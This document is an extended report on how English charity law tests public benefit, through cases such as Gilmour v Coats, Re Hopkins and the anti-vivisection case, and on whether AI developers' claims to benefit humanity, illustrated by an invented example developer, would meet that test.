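# How charity law decides what counts as public benefit, and what that means for beneficial AI

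## What the law means by a charity and by public benefit

In the law of England and Wales, a charity is an institution that exists only for charitable purposes and comes under the control of the High Court. It may be a trust, a company or an unincorporated association. A purpose is charitable if it fits one of the kinds that Parliament has listed and is also for the public benefit. Lawyers call this second condition the public benefit requirement, and judges have applied it, under one name or another, for about four centuries.

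The legal meaning of charity differs from the everyday one. A school that charges high fees to well-off families can be a charity, but a fund to pay one sick neighbour's bills cannot, because it helps a named person rather than the wider public.

Companies that build artificial intelligence now make similar claims. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity under American law, and its stated mission is to ensure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity. Most AI developers are not charities and do not want to be. But few other institutions have spent as long as the English courts deciding whether a declared good purpose benefits the public, and their test can be used to assess the developers' claims.

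### Why the status matters

In *The Independent Schools Council v The Charity Commission for England and Wales* (2011), a case about fee-charging private schools, the Upper Tribunal listed the consequences of being a charity. A charitable trust can last for ever, whereas English law limits how long a private trust may tie up property. A charity also pays less tax and has a better reputation, which helps it raise money. In return, it accepts regulation by the Charity Commission, which registers charities in England and Wales, and the attorney general may intervene to protect its charitable purposes on the public's behalf.

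Tax reliefs for charities and their donors came to about £7.39 billion in the year to April 2026, according to the *2026 Charity Tax Reliefs Statistics tables* (2026) from HMRC, the British tax authority. Donors received £2.34 billion of that. The rest went to charities and some amateur sports clubs, mostly as relief from business rates, the tax on commercial premises, and as Gift Aid, through which a charity reclaims income tax that a donor has already paid on a gift. Because so much money is at stake, many of the leading cases are disputes with the tax authorities. Many of the others began with relatives who stood to inherit if a gift in a will turned out not to be charitable.

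The beneficiaries of a private trust can sue if the trustees misuse the property, but nobody owns a charity's property for their own benefit, so the attorney general and the Commission act against misuse instead. If a charity's purpose becomes useless or impossible, the trustees may not share out the property and must seek to move it to a purpose close to the original one, under a doctrine called cy-près.

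### From a list of 1601 to the Charities Act 2011

In 1601 Parliament passed a statute against fraud and neglect by people who held charitable gifts. Its preamble listed purposes for which donors had given, including relief of "aged impotent and poore people", the upkeep of sick and maimed soldiers, schools and university scholars, the repair of bridges, sea-banks and highways, the marriages of poor maids, and the ransom of captives. Although the list was not meant as a definition, judges came to use it as what Lord Macnaghten later called "a sort of index or chart". They asked whether a new kind of gift resembled something in the preamble, or something an earlier court had accepted because of such a resemblance. By 1968 the House of Lords, then the highest court, had accepted cremation as a charitable purpose in this way.

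The words "public benefit" do not appear in the preamble, and for a long time judges treated the idea as part of what charity meant. Kindness alone did not make a gift charitable, however. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1805), a woman had left property for "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as the bishop should approve. Her relatives challenged the gift and won, because benevolence is broader than charity and no court could supervise such an open-ended purpose. Their barrister, Sir Samuel Romilly, had argued that every charity relieves the poor, advances learning, advances religion or serves "general public utility".

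Lord Macnaghten reworked Romilly's scheme in *Income Tax Special Commissioners v Pemsel*, decided by the House of Lords in 1891. The case concerned tax on the income of a trust for Moravian missions abroad. The judges had to decide whether "charitable purposes" in a British tax statute had its English meaning or its Scottish one, which required some relief of poverty. They chose the English meaning by four votes to two, and Macnaghten wrote that charity has "four principal divisions". Three of them cover gifts that relieve poverty, promote education or promote religion, and the fourth takes in anything else that benefits the community. Lawyers sorted cases by these divisions for more than a century. The Upper Tribunal pointed out that the passage filled less than one page of an eighteen-page speech. Macnaghten was classifying charities, and he did not suggest that every educational or religious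 trust must be charitable.

Parliament first wrote a general definition into statute in the Charities Act 2006, whose definition took effect in April 2008. The *Charities Act 2011* re-enacted it. Under section 2, a charitable purpose is one that falls within the list in section 3 and is for the public benefit. Section 3 has thirteen entries, and they include:

- the prevention or relief of poverty
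- the advancement of education
- the advancement of religion
- the advancement of health or the saving of lives
- the advancement of the arts, culture, heritage or science
- the advancement of human rights
- the advancement of environmental protection
- the advancement of animal welfare

The last entry covers whatever the old law accepted and anything reasonably analogous to it, so the statute keeps the old method of deciding by resemblance. An AI research body would most naturally rely on education or science.

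Section 4 forbids presuming that any particular kind of purpose is for the public benefit. It also keeps the meaning "public benefit" already had in charity law. Parliament made public benefit an express condition but left the earlier cases to define it. Morris (2016), in *Elasticity of the Boundaries in England and Wales*, judged that the move to a statutory definition had created the greatest scope for shifting the boundary of charity, and asked in her subtitle whether the opportunity had been lost.

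The change to the presumptions proved smaller than many people had hoped or feared. Lord Wright had said in 1947 that benefit "may be prima facie assumed" for poverty, education and religion. The Upper Tribunal read this as a description of how a sensible judge works. The judge starts out disposed to think that teaching children is good for the community, and wants evidence only if something about the particular trust raises a doubt. That is a finding of fact, which a judge may still make without calling witnesses. The tribunal therefore rejected the common belief that private schools would now have to justify themselves in a way they never had before. However, a judge starts out with this disposition only when the purpose is familiar, not when it is novel.

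### The two aspects of public benefit

The Charity Commission's statutory guidance, *Public benefit: the public benefit requirement* (2013), splits the requirement into two aspects. Under the benefit aspect, a purpose must do identifiable good that can be proved by evidence where necessary, and any harm that results from the purpose must not outweigh that good. The benefit need not be measurable (the Commission's example is the improvement of someone's taste by looking at art). Emergency aid after a natural disaster needs no proof, but the Commission may ask for evidence that a therapy heals or that a training course teaches. Harm counts if it can reasonably be expected to result from the purpose. The more obvious the benefit, the clearer and more substantial the evidence of harm has to be, which favours purposes that everyone already thinks are good.

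Personal opinions, for or against, do not decide whether a gift benefits the public. In 1923 a judge refused charitable status to a gift for training spiritualist mediums because nobody had produced real evidence that it would help the public. He said that if a donor's own belief were enough, people could set up perpetual trusts to teach poodles to dance.

To satisfy the public aspect, a purpose must benefit the public in general or a sufficient section of the public, meaning a group of possible beneficiaries that is wide enough, and defined in the right way, to count as the public. The group has no minimum size. The inhabitants of a town normally qualify, but the employees of one firm normally do not, however many they are, because they share a private link, known as a personal nexus. Any gain to particular people must also be incidental, which the Commission explains as "a necessary result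 or by-product" of carrying out the purpose. A hospital patient's recovery, for example, is a personal gain that is incidental in this sense. Charities that relieve poverty need to satisfy only the benefit aspect.

The Commission applies both aspects to each purpose separately, so an institution cannot make up for a doubtful purpose with an excellent one.

A purpose can pass on both aspects and still not be charitable, since it must also fit the statutory list. Lord Cave said in 1924, in a case about a gift for patriotic purposes, that it was not enough to show that the purposes were for the public welfare. The Charity Commission gives a more recent example in *Public benefit: Analysis of the law relating to public benefit* (2013), a landlord that provided housing without limiting it to people in charitable need. The courts held in 2012 that this purpose was outside the law of charity, although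 more housing is useful. A purpose can also appear to fit the list but fail on public benefit. No court would accept a school for pickpockets as a charity, even if it called itself educational and admitted everyone.

### Purposes and activities

Whether an organisation is a charity depends on its purposes or, in the Upper Tribunal's words, on "what it was established to do not on what it does". To identify those purposes, a court or the Commission reads the governing document, usually a passage called the objects clause, as a reasonable person with the relevant background knowledge would. The founders' motives are irrelevant.

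Courts use an institution's activities mainly as evidence. If it has no written constitution, its conduct may be the only guide to its purposes. In one case about a private hospital, the judges worked out its purposes from things like how it charged patients and what it did for the community. Activities also help when the wording of a constitution is ambiguous, or when a court cannot tell whether a purpose is beneficial without considering what pursuing it would lead to. Lord Justice Buckley gave the example of a body set up to propagate a particular doctrine, where a judge would need to know what the doctrine was.

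Once a charity exists, its activities also matter because its trustees have a duty to carry out its purposes for the public benefit. The benefit must be the kind that the purpose is meant to provide. A children's school that lends its classrooms for adult evening classes does good, but the classes contribute little or nothing to meeting this duty. Trustees who fail in the duty can be ordered to comply, but the institution normally remains a charity.

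The standard for judging trustees is also looser. Courts and the Commission do not choose the best decision for them, and under the Commission's short guide, *Public benefit: rules for charities*, any decision within the range that trustees could properly make counts as a right one. This limits how much anyone can learn about an AI developer from charity law. Judges examine the stated aim quite closely, but for most conduct they ask only whether reasonable trustees, acting in good faith and on the relevant facts, could have chosen it.

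### Who decides, and how

The Commission decides whether an applicant is a charity and keeps the register. An applicant who disagrees can go to the First-tier Tribunal and then to the Upper Tribunal, as the Commission explains in *What makes a charity (CC4)* (2013), though the right to bring such challenges has limits. The High Court keeps its older control over charities. The attorney general can also put a question of law to the tribunal without waiting for a problem at a particular charity, and did so about private schools in 2010. Trustees must take the Commission's guidance into account, though it is not itself the law. In the schools case, the Upper Tribunal upheld, in principle, a challenge to an earlier version of the guidance.

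None of these bodies works from a general definition of public benefit. The Upper Tribunal wrote that there is "no touchstone" and that the cases supply only examples of purposes that did or did not qualify. This is partly because a judge who finds a group of beneficiaries too narrow can stop there without defining benefit. The different kinds of charity also developed separately, with one measure for education, another for religion and perhaps another for poverty. Lord Simonds said in 1949 that the law of charity had developed "not logically but empirically", and he warned against applying a rule from one kind to another by analogy. Opinion about what is good for society also changes, so a purpose that qualified in 1700 might fail on the evidence available in 1900.

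Several committees have tried to write a better definition, but the Upper Tribunal thought none had produced one more useful than the case law. Relying on cases is flexible, and it let judges extend charity from sea-banks to cremation without a new statute. But it also means nobody can be sure how the law will treat something really new. A lawyer asked about a general-purpose AI model would have to look for the nearest decided case, and the answer would depend a good deal on whether that case was about a university, a library or a business.

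### The American rules

American law grew from the same English roots, but its best-known test is in the federal tax code. Section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code exempts organisations "organized and operated exclusively" for religious, charitable, scientific, educational and a few other purposes. The word "operated" makes conduct part of the test, which in England it mostly is not. The organisation must serve a public interest rather than a private one, and none of its net earnings may go to private shareholders or insiders. Lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work, and it may not take part in election campaigns at all. The federal tax authority can withdraw the exemption. The states are mainly responsible for supervising the charity's property, and their attorneys general can go to court to keep assets devoted to the purpose for which the charity holds them, including when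 the charity wants to sell a business or reorganise.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests with a public benefit stated in its charter. It is not a charity, and its shareholders may keep the profits.

### The example developer

This report uses an invented company, the example developer, to show how these rules would apply to an AI business. The company offers a general-purpose AI model that 300 million people use free of charge. Another 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, which brings in $4.8 billion a year, and 500 firms each pay $2 million a year, $1 billion in total, for a stronger model that no one else can use. The company does not offer its service in 40 countries. It publishes a third of its research. Investors own 75% of it and a charity owns the other 25%. It lobbies for a law that would require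 AI developers to have a licence, and it says that its work will benefit all of humanity.

The example developer could not register as a charity in England, whether or not AI is good for people. A charity must have only charitable purposes, and the developer exists partly to enrich its investors.

Suppose a new charity with no investors copied the example developer's claim, "to benefit all of humanity", into its objects clause. The phrase matches nothing on the statutory list, and a purpose too vague for a court to enforce cannot be charitable, so the founders would have to say how they would benefit humanity, perhaps by advancing science or health. They might then have to produce evidence that the work does good, answer any evidence of harm, and show who could receive the benefit. The example developer could be asked for the same things, and the last would be difficult because the developer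 shuts out 40 countries and reserves its best model for 500 customers.

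## Gilmour v Coats and Re Hopkins: benefits that cannot yet be proved

A charity's founders may have to provide evidence that its purpose does good. In *Gilmour v Coats* (1949), the House of Lords had to decide what follows when no evidence could confirm the claimed good. The Charity Commission still relies on the case when a claimed benefit is hard to prove.

### The Carmelites of Notting Hill

In June 1946 Evelyn Coats put money in trust for a Carmelite priory in Notting Hill, west London. The priory would benefit only if its purposes were charitable, and otherwise the money was to go elsewhere. The nuns took vows of poverty, chastity and obedience and kept strict silence. They spent their days in prayer, spiritual reading and work in their cells, and did no teaching, nursing or visiting of the poor. Three courts in turn ruled that the priory's purposes were not charitable. *The appeal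 heard and dismissed by the House of Lords*, a short item in The Spectator from April 1949, gave the sum as £500 and remarked that the costs must have far exceeded it, but supposed that there might have been a principle at stake.

The priory was plainly religious, and advancing religion was an accepted charitable purpose, so the dispute was about whether the priory benefited the public. Its lawyers argued that it did so in three ways.

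One claimed benefit was prayer itself. According to the affidavit, as summarised in Meakin (2016), *Gilmour v Coats Revisited*, the Catholic Church taught that the prayers and penances of contemplative nuns were especially effective because their way of life brought them so close to God. If that was true, the whole world benefited. Lord Simonds did not deny it, and noted that the House of Lords began its own daily business with prayers. But he said the benefit was "manifestly not susceptible of proof", and "the court can act only on proof". The Church's teaching showed what Catholics believed, but a court could not treat that belief as proof that the prayers had any effect.

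The lawyers also relied on edification, meaning the improving effect of the nuns' example on other Catholics and some people outside the church. This is a more ordinary benefit, since a witness can say that the nuns' example changed how he lives. The judges rejected it as too vague and remote. Lord Simonds adopted the words of an Irish judge, Mr Justice Black, who had pointed out that almost any good activity has some "repercussions" for the wider community, even if people take part only for their own sake. If repercussions were enough, nearly every private association could be a charity, so the courts had to set a limit.

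Their last argument was that any woman with a vocation could join. They compared the priory to a scholarship open to anyone, which is charitable even though few people win it. Lord Simonds refused to apply a rule from education to religion. The comparison also has a simpler weakness, which is that open entry determines who may receive a benefit but doesn't show that one exists.

Convents could still be charities. In *Cocks v Manners* (1871), which the House of Lords followed, the judge refused charitable status to nuns who sought their own salvation through religious exercises. He accepted another convent in the same will because its nuns taught the ignorant and nursed the sick. Later judges have looked for some contact with the public. In 1962 one accepted a synagogue that had started with 30 to 40 worshippers, because its members lived in the wider world. In *Re Hetherington*, the judge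 held that a religious rite celebrated in private was not charitable, but that a service open to the public could be, because it might improve the people who came.

Nobody in that last case had to prove that attending a service improves anyone. The courts therefore demand proof that the nuns influence outsiders, but more or less assume that a congregation is improved by attending. Meakin, a charity lawyer, thinks the House of Lords set too high a standard. He points to *Re Watson* (1973), in which a judge upheld a trust to publish one man's fundamentalist Christian writings. Theologians had told the court that the writings had no worth, but the judge assumed a benefit because they did not undermine religion or morality. A reader replied to Meakin that charities receive tax relief at public expense, and that being harmless is not a good enough reason for a subsidy.

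The reader has the stronger argument under current law. Lord Greene said in the Court of Appeal in *Gilmour* that the opposite of "beneficial to the public" is "non-beneficial", so a purpose can fail the public benefit test without doing any harm. The Charity Commission's *Analysis of the law underpinning The Advancement of Religion* (2008) takes the same position and does not treat *Re Watson* as binding where it conflicts with *Gilmour*. If a benefit has been neither proved nor disproved, the Commission must refuse to register the organisation.

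### What the donor believed

Lord Simonds said that the belief that nuns' prayers would help the world did not make a gift to them valid, just as a donor's belief did not make a gift for any other purpose valid. The leading authority was *Re Hummeltenberg* (1923), in which a testator had left £3,000 to the London Spiritualistic Alliance towards a college for training mediums. He no doubt thought that this would help humanity, but Mr Justice Russell held that the court had to form its own opinion from the evidence.

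Anyone may spend money on training mediums while alive, but charitable status gives a purpose legal privileges that outlast the donor. The donor therefore cannot be the one who decides whether the purpose deserves those privileges.

Spiritualists later found another route to charitable status. In *Sacred Hands Spiritual Centre* (2003), the Charity Commission agreed to register a spiritualist body it had at first turned down, after the body revised its objects. The Commission considered whether spiritualism was a religion and whether it benefited the public. It did not need to decide whether mediums can reach the dead, because courts do not inquire into whether a religion is true.

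An AI company cannot use that route. Even if its founders are convinced that their work will save millions of lives, their conviction has no legal weight, just as Hummeltenberg's had none.

### Miss Hopkins and the manuscripts

Evelyn May Hopkins died in April 1961 and left a third of the residue of her estate, about £6,500, to the Francis Bacon Society, whose members mostly believed that Bacon had written Shakespeare's plays. The Society was to use the money "towards finding the Bacon-Shakespeare Manuscripts". The Society was a registered charity, but because she had tied the money to one purpose, that purpose had to be charitable in its own right. If it was not, her relatives stood to inherit. *Baconiana* (1965), the Society's journal, printed the experts' affidavits and Mr Justice Wilberforce's July 1964 judgment in *Re Hopkins*.

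The relatives' experts were Kenneth Muir, a professor of English at Liverpool, and John Crow, who taught English literature in London. Both were certain that Bacon had not written the plays. They said scholars had been looking for Shakespeare's manuscripts since the eighteenth century and had tried all the probable places. Any papers buried in his grave would have rotted long ago, because the grave is close to the River Avon.

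The Society's witnesses replied on each point. Edward Pyddoke, of London University's Institute of Archaeology, said that plant and animal material can last for thousands of years in waterlogged peat or constantly dry conditions, so papers in the tomb might have survived. Roderick Eagle, a retired marine insurance adjuster, listed six unsearched tombs and monuments and mentioned unexamined chests of documents in country houses. The most useful witness was probably the Oxford historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, because he was not a Baconian. He thought Shakespeare of Stratford had written the plays, but that the evidence favoured this view only slightly and new material could change that. He added that a settled scholarly tradition can inhibit even good scholars.

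Before he reached the question of charity, Wilberforce considered the argument that the search was too futile for a court to allow. The relatives' barrister called it a wild goose chase, and Wilberforce answered that "wild geese can, with good fortune, be apprehended". He accepted that finding a manuscript was unlikely, but said the same had been true of many discoveries, and mentioned the tomb of Tutankhamen and the Dead Sea Scrolls. He concluded that success was not so improbable that a court should stop the search at the outset.

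He then held that the purpose was charitable, because the discovery of even one manuscript would be "of the highest value to history and to literature". Wilberforce rejected the relatives' argument that a manuscript would add nothing because the plays were already in print. He thought a manuscript would probably settle who wrote the plays, which was enough benefit in itself, and might also improve the text or the dating.

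Wilberforce's reading of the will helped the Society. The relatives said that Miss Hopkins had meant any papers that would support the case for Bacon. Wilberforce decided that she had meant the manuscripts of the plays themselves, whoever had written them, so the money would pay for research that might prove her wrong. He did not have to decide who the author was.

### Unprovable and improbable

The courts refused to treat the gift to the nuns as charitable but upheld Miss Hopkins's, although the experts on her relatives' side thought her project almost hopeless. The two cases involved different kinds of uncertainty.

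In *Re Hopkins* everyone could say what success would look like. If searchers had opened a vault at Stratford and found a play in an Elizabethan hand, the relatives' experts would have had to admit that the search had succeeded. Finding nothing would also have been evidence. No event could settle the nuns' claim in *Gilmour v Coats* that their prayers benefited the public, because a year of peace might be an answer to those prayers, and so might a year of war that would otherwise have been worse.

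The cases also differed in what was uncertain. The search Miss Hopkins funded might never find a manuscript, but a manuscript would be valuable. The nuns were certain to carry out their purpose, since they prayed every day, but nobody could show that their prayers helped the public. A purpose can therefore be charitable despite a low chance of success if success would clearly be valuable, but certainty that the work will be done doesn't make up for a lack of evidence that it benefits the public.

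A project can be too improbable to qualify as charitable, but Wilberforce did not say where the limit lies. A gift to build a perpetual motion machine would presumably fail, because physicists could testify that such a machine is impossible. He also did not ask whether the £6,500 would have done more good elsewhere. Charity law sets a minimum standard, and a donor may fund a poor idea that meets it.

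### Obvious benefits, enlightened opinion and experts

Courts do not always require proof that a purpose is beneficial. Mr Justice Vaisey said in 1952 that some purposes are so obviously beneficial that it would be absurd to call for evidence. The case concerned the will of Charlotte Shaw, wife of the playwright George Bernard Shaw. She had left money to bring fine art to the people of Ireland and to teach them subjects such as elocution and self-control. Judges also take notice of facts that everybody knows, and they look at what Parliament has approved. In the cremation case of 1968, it helped that Parliament had already provided for crematoria by statute.

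Charity law has a separate test for intangible benefits. Lord Wright said in 1947 that such a benefit may be enough if it has "approval by the common understanding of enlightened opinion for the time being". This is how charity law can accept art and good citizenship. Meakin worries that the test makes religion vulnerable as society becomes more secular. He is probably right, since the test depends on what informed people currently agree about. It therefore favours benefits that have become uncontroversial over new or disputed ones.

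If the judge cannot assess a benefit alone, the parties call experts. In *Re Pinion* (1965) a man had left his studio and its contents, including his own paintings, to be kept together as a museum. Museums are often charities, but the experts agreed that the paintings were bad and the rest of the collection was poor. Wilberforce upheld the gift. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, refusing to make the public accept what one judge called a "mass of junk".

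The experts in *Re Pinion* said that the collection was worthless, and since the trust could produce nothing else, it had no public benefit. In *Re Hopkins*, the relatives' experts, Muir and Crow, said mainly that the searchers would not find anything. A respected historian thought the question was still open, whereas nobody of any standing defended Mr Pinion's taste.

### Complementary medicine

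Complementary medicine is harder than either case, because its practitioners often make claims that scientists can test, and the tests often give weak or conflicting results. The Charity Commission's guidance on health charities requires sufficient evidence that a therapy works. How much is sufficient depends on whether practitioners claim to diagnose, cure, treat or merely relieve a condition, and on whether patients have the therapy alongside conventional medicine or instead of it. For a long time the Commission's main guide was a 2000 report by a House of Lords committee, which grouped therapies partly by how well research supported them. In 2002 the Commission accepted a trust of spiritual healers as a charity on this basis.

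The Good Thinking Society, which campaigns against pseudoscience, later threatened legal action over the charitable status of bodies that promote homeopathy. The Commission responded with a public consultation in 2017. It asked, among other things, what it should do when studies conflict, and whether general acceptance of a therapy could replace evidence that it works. When it finished the review in 2018, it kept its position that stronger claims need stronger proof. An organisation that says it can cure a disease needs objective scientific evidence, while one that offers comfort to people having conventional treatment can rely more on what patients report.

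This is a sensible way to deal with mixed evidence, and it applies easily to other fields. It also gives organisations a reason to claim less. A charity that cannot prove its therapy shrinks tumours can still say, with some evidence, that people feel calmer afterwards.

### When research is charitable

Researchers cannot prove in advance what they will find, so the courts have developed separate conditions for research. These began with a 1957 case about George Bernard Shaw's will, which left money for research into a new British alphabet and for propaganda in favour of it. Mr Justice Harman held that this was not charitable. He said that increasing knowledge is not a charitable purpose unless it is combined with teaching or education.

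Read strictly, that would have excluded most research institutes, but Wilberforce gave "education" a wide meaning in *Re Hopkins*. Research qualifies if it educates the researcher, leads to something that will pass into the common store of educational material, or adds to knowledge that can be communicated. Private research for the members of a society would not normally qualify. In this case, he thought that anyone who found a Shakespeare manuscript was bound to publish the news.

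Christopher Slade, the barrister who won that case for the Francis Bacon Society, became a judge and restated the law on research trusts in *McGovern v Attorney General* (1982), a case about an Amnesty International trust that is better known for what he said on politics. He set three conditions: the subject must be useful to study, the plan must be to share the knowledge with others, and the trust must benefit the public or a sufficiently important section of it. The Charity Commission's *Analysis of the law underpinning The Advancement of Education* (2008) repeats these conditions. Slade added that if the founding document does not mention publication, a court will readily assume that the founders intended it.

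Whether a subject is useful can still be disputed. In January 2026 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals from the Commission, refused to register a research network for the study of esoteric practices such as alchemy, astrology and Druidry. *Andrea Centore & Anor v The Charity Commission for England and Wales* (2026) cites *Re Hummeltenberg* for the rule that a topic must be worthy of study. The applicants had to prove their case, and the tribunal found their witnesses vague and lacking in empirical evidence. It did not accept that future research might meet the legal test, or that the Commission could register the network first and police it afterwards.

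The main problem for the applicants in 2026 was that they could not say where their subject ended. The tribunal was also concerned that the network would support people who practised private rituals. *Re Hopkins* was different because Miss Hopkins had named an object that somebody could look for, even though part of the winning evidence was a retired insurance adjuster's list of tombs. A tribunal decision at this level does not bind other courts, so it is weak authority on which subjects deserve study.

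American tax law is more flexible about sharing results. Federal regulations require a scientific organisation to carry on its research in the public interest. It can do this by making its patents, formulas and other results available to the public without discrimination, by doing research for the federal government or a state, or by directing its research towards benefiting the public. The last of these includes publishing what it learns, looking for a cure for a disease, or helping an area attract new industry. Ordinary product testing of the kind manufacturers do is not scientific research for this purpose. An organisation that works only for its creators, or keeps most of its patents to itself, will usually not qualify.

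### The example developer's claims

The example developer says that its work benefits humanity, which is really a bundle of claims that need different evidence.

The developer can prove some of these benefits now. Its records show how many people use the free model, and anyone can read its published research. Millions of subscribers pay every month, which is good evidence that they find the service useful, but this is a private benefit of the sort that any business provides. Popularity alone would not satisfy a court, since people also pay for things that do them no good. A judge would probably need little persuading that a familiar aim, such as teaching a child algebra, is beneficial. The developer might still have to show that the model teaches algebra, which it could do with a controlled trial comparing pupils who use the model with pupils who do not.

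Suppose the developer also says its researchers will use the model to find a cure for pancreatic cancer within ten years. Most oncologists might think this unlikely, but it would still be a good claim in charity law, because clinical trials would show whether a drug worked and nobody disputes that a cure would be worth having. The claim resembles the search for the Shakespeare manuscript in Re Hopkins, with more at stake. Slade's conditions would then matter more than the chance of success. The developer would have to intend to share what it learned, but it keeps two-thirds of its research to itself.

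Other claims would fail however long anyone waited. Suppose the developer says that AI is safer because a responsible company like itself is among the leaders. Testing that would require knowing how the industry would have developed without the company. People can argue sensibly about this, and an economist might estimate part of the answer, such as whether rivals copied the company's safety methods. But the general claim resembles the argument from edification, because the company's example is supposed to benefit people it never deals with. Almost any company could make the same claim.

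### Is AGI nearer the nuns or the manuscripts?

The broadest claim in the industry is the one behind OpenAI's mission, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will benefit all of humanity.

The first argument for treating this claim like the search for manuscripts is that people could observe AGI's effects. Economists could see whether incomes rose in poor countries, and doctors could see whether fewer people died of particular diseases. A court could not reject the claim merely because the goal is difficult, since Wilberforce allowed a search that the specialists thought pointless. AI developers also have better evidence than Miss Hopkins had. No one had ever found a manuscript of a Shakespeare play, whereas AI systems already exist, and researchers can measure what they do for pupils, patients or programmers. Benefits to knowledge would count too, even if nobody made money from them.

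The case for treating AGI like the nuns' prayers is that a court needs proof of benefit when it makes its decision. The Commission says that benefit must be proved at that time, and the 2026 tribunal would not accept what future research might show. A deeper difficulty is that informed people disagree about whether AGI would be good for humanity even if developers succeed in building it. Some expect great wealth and better medicine, while others expect mass unemployment or an irreversible disaster. *Re Hopkins* does not solve this, because Wilberforce was sure that the manuscript would be valuable if someone found it. A court considering AGI would have no common understanding of enlightened opinion to rely on. The words "all of humanity" add to the difficulty, because the developer would have to show a benefit reaching everyone, much as the nuns' prayers were supposed to reach the world at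 large. A determined believer could also explain away any bad result by saying that the real benefits had not arrived yet.

At present, the claim is closer to the nuns' claim about prayer. The comparison is unfair to AI developers in one respect, because evidence about AGI may exist one day, while evidence about prayer that a court would accept never could. That makes no difference to a regulator who has to decide this year, but it does mean that a developer, unlike the priory, could improve its position by breaking the claim into parts and testing each one.

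"To build AGI for the benefit of humanity" would probably fail as a charitable purpose, but "To research the early detection of cancer using AI, and to publish the results" would probably pass, even if the researchers were unlikely to succeed. The example developer could immediately adopt the second aim for part of its work. It would then have to publish results that it now keeps to itself, and it could no longer cite one project's success as proof that all its work is good for the world.

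## The anti-vivisection case: weighing benefit against harm

A purpose can do proven good and still fail the public benefit requirement, because judges also weigh its detriment, the harm that pursuing it would cause. The leading case is *National Anti-Vivisection Society v Commissioners of Inland Revenue*, decided in 1947 but usually dated 1948, when it was reported. The House of Lords weighed the moral gain from ending experiments on live animals against the resulting loss of medical knowledge.

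### The society and its aim

Radan (2013), in *Antivivisection and Charity*, traces the society to a public outcry in the 1870s. At a medical conference in Norwich in 1874, a French scientist tied two unsedated dogs to a table and injected them with absinthe to bring on seizures. Parliament responded with the Cruelty to Animals Act 1876, which allowed painful experiments under licence and usually required an anaesthetic. Frances Power Cobbe, who had founded the society the year before, thought the Act conceded too much to the scientists, and the society began to campaign for a ban. By the 1940s it wanted to stop every experiment on a living animal, painful or not.

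Gifts to protect animals were already charitable because judges reasoned that kindness to animals makes people kinder in general, which one of them said in 1915 would "elevate the human race". They did not count the animals' welfare as a public benefit in itself. In 1895 Mr Justice Chitty had accepted the society and a similar body as charities on much the same basis. He declined to decide whether a ban on vivisection would help the community, saying that the court "stands neutral" on this question.

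The tax authorities challenged that status over £2,876 of investment income for the year to April 1943. The Special Commissioners, who heard tax appeals, listened to several eminent witnesses for the Crown. They found it "proved conclusively" that much medical knowledge came from animal experiments, which had led to many valuable cures and had prevented or relieved a great deal of suffering in people and animals. They also found that a ban would seriously hinder further discoveries.

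The society offered no evidence that its campaign made anybody more humane. The Commissioners assumed in its favour that it might have had some such effect, but still found that the damage to medicine and public health would far outweigh it. They allowed the tax claim only because they thought Chitty's decision bound them. The High Court reversed their decision, a majority of the Court of Appeal agreed, and the Lords dismissed the society's appeal by four votes to one.

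The Lords also held that the society was political because its main aim was to change an Act of Parliament, and this alone would have been enough to deny it charitable status. The rule against political purposes has its own line of cases, including later ones involving Amnesty and Greenpeace.

### Morals against medicine

The society's lawyers said that a court should not compare a moral benefit with a material one or choose between two ethical outlooks. They argued that once a judge accepted that a purpose did some good, its side effects were irrelevant. The attorney general replied that a judge had to consider all the consequences, moral and material, and reach an overall conclusion.

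Lord Wright took the attorney general's side. He thought Chitty's neutrality was illogical, because a judge who does not know whether a gift benefits the public cannot declare it charitable. He saw no special difficulty in comparing moral and material benefits, since people choose between them in ordinary life and politicians do it constantly. He also thought the society had described the choice unfairly, because a scientist who experiments to cure disease is doing a moral duty too, so there were moral considerations on both sides. Even the dissenting judge, Lord Porter, accepted that point.

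Lord Wright thought that pain to "some hundreds of animals" might spare millions of people from suffering. That number now seems far too low, since Radan reports 3.79 million procedures on animals in the United Kingdom in 2011 alone. But a larger figure probably wouldn't have changed his conclusion, because he gave human suffering much more weight than animal suffering.

The society could offer only what he called "a vague and problematical moral elevation" against this. He doubted that anything so intangible could count as a benefit. If it could not, the society failed without any weighing of benefit against harm.

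The society also tried to separate the direct results of a ban from its indirect effects. Lord Wright called that division "arbitrary and unreal". He said a court judging a proposed change must consider all the resulting circumstances, which "must be foreseen or imagined". Lord Simonds found it "a strange and bewildering idea" that a court should notice the good in the society's aim and ignore the evil. He could not accept that a court should look after a trust whose success would be a calamity for the community.

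The judges asked whether the society's success would be a good thing, although nobody expected it to succeed. Lord Normand said that its immediate prospects were negligible. The majority made no allowance for that, just as Mr Justice Wilberforce later made none for the long odds against finding a Shakespeare manuscript. Once success was assumed, the harm was close to certain, because a ban on experiments would necessarily prevent whatever discoveries they would have led to.

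### Lord Porter's dissent

Lord Porter thought that judges should ask only whether a gift belonged to a class that the law treats as beneficial. Gifts to protect animals were such a class, so they were charitable unless they were mere fads or broke a rule of public policy. He noted that Mr Justice Russell, in the case about spiritualist mediums, had spoken of a gift that "is or may be" for the public benefit. Lord Porter could not see why Russell had added "or may be" if judges had to find that the good outweighed the harm.

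His practical worry was about evidence. He imagined "the severest contest between two sets of witnesses" over a religious gift, and he could see no method for deciding how far the harm must outweigh the benefit before a gift failed. The majority gave no figure or formula, and did not need one because the Crown's evidence was overwhelming and the society's was missing.

The majority were right on the main point. Under Lord Porter's rule, a familiar kind of purpose would stay charitable however much damage it did, unless it breached public policy, and the law would subsidise the damage. But his question about the scale is still unanswered, and it matters a great deal when the evidence is more evenly balanced.

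### When the evidence changes

In the Court of Appeal, Lord Greene had warned that if harm counted, someone could always reopen an old charity's status by producing new evidence. Lord Simonds accepted this uncertainty. Victorian officials had come to think that doles did the poor more harm than good, and the Court of Appeal had let them move much of a Kensington fund for the needy into education. Lord Simonds said that if someone now left money to relieve the poor in one particular way, and the evidence showed that this injured the community, the gift would not be charitable, though a court might have upheld it three hundred years earlier.

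When this happens to an established charity, the donor's heirs cannot reclaim the money, and the trustees must apply for a cy-près scheme to redirect it.

An organisation can also gain charitable status that it was once refused. In 1928 the courts decided that the General Medical Council, which registers and disciplines British doctors, was not a charity because it mainly served the medical profession. The Charity Commission accepted it as a charity in 2001, after the Council's powers had changed and the National Health Service had transformed medical practice.

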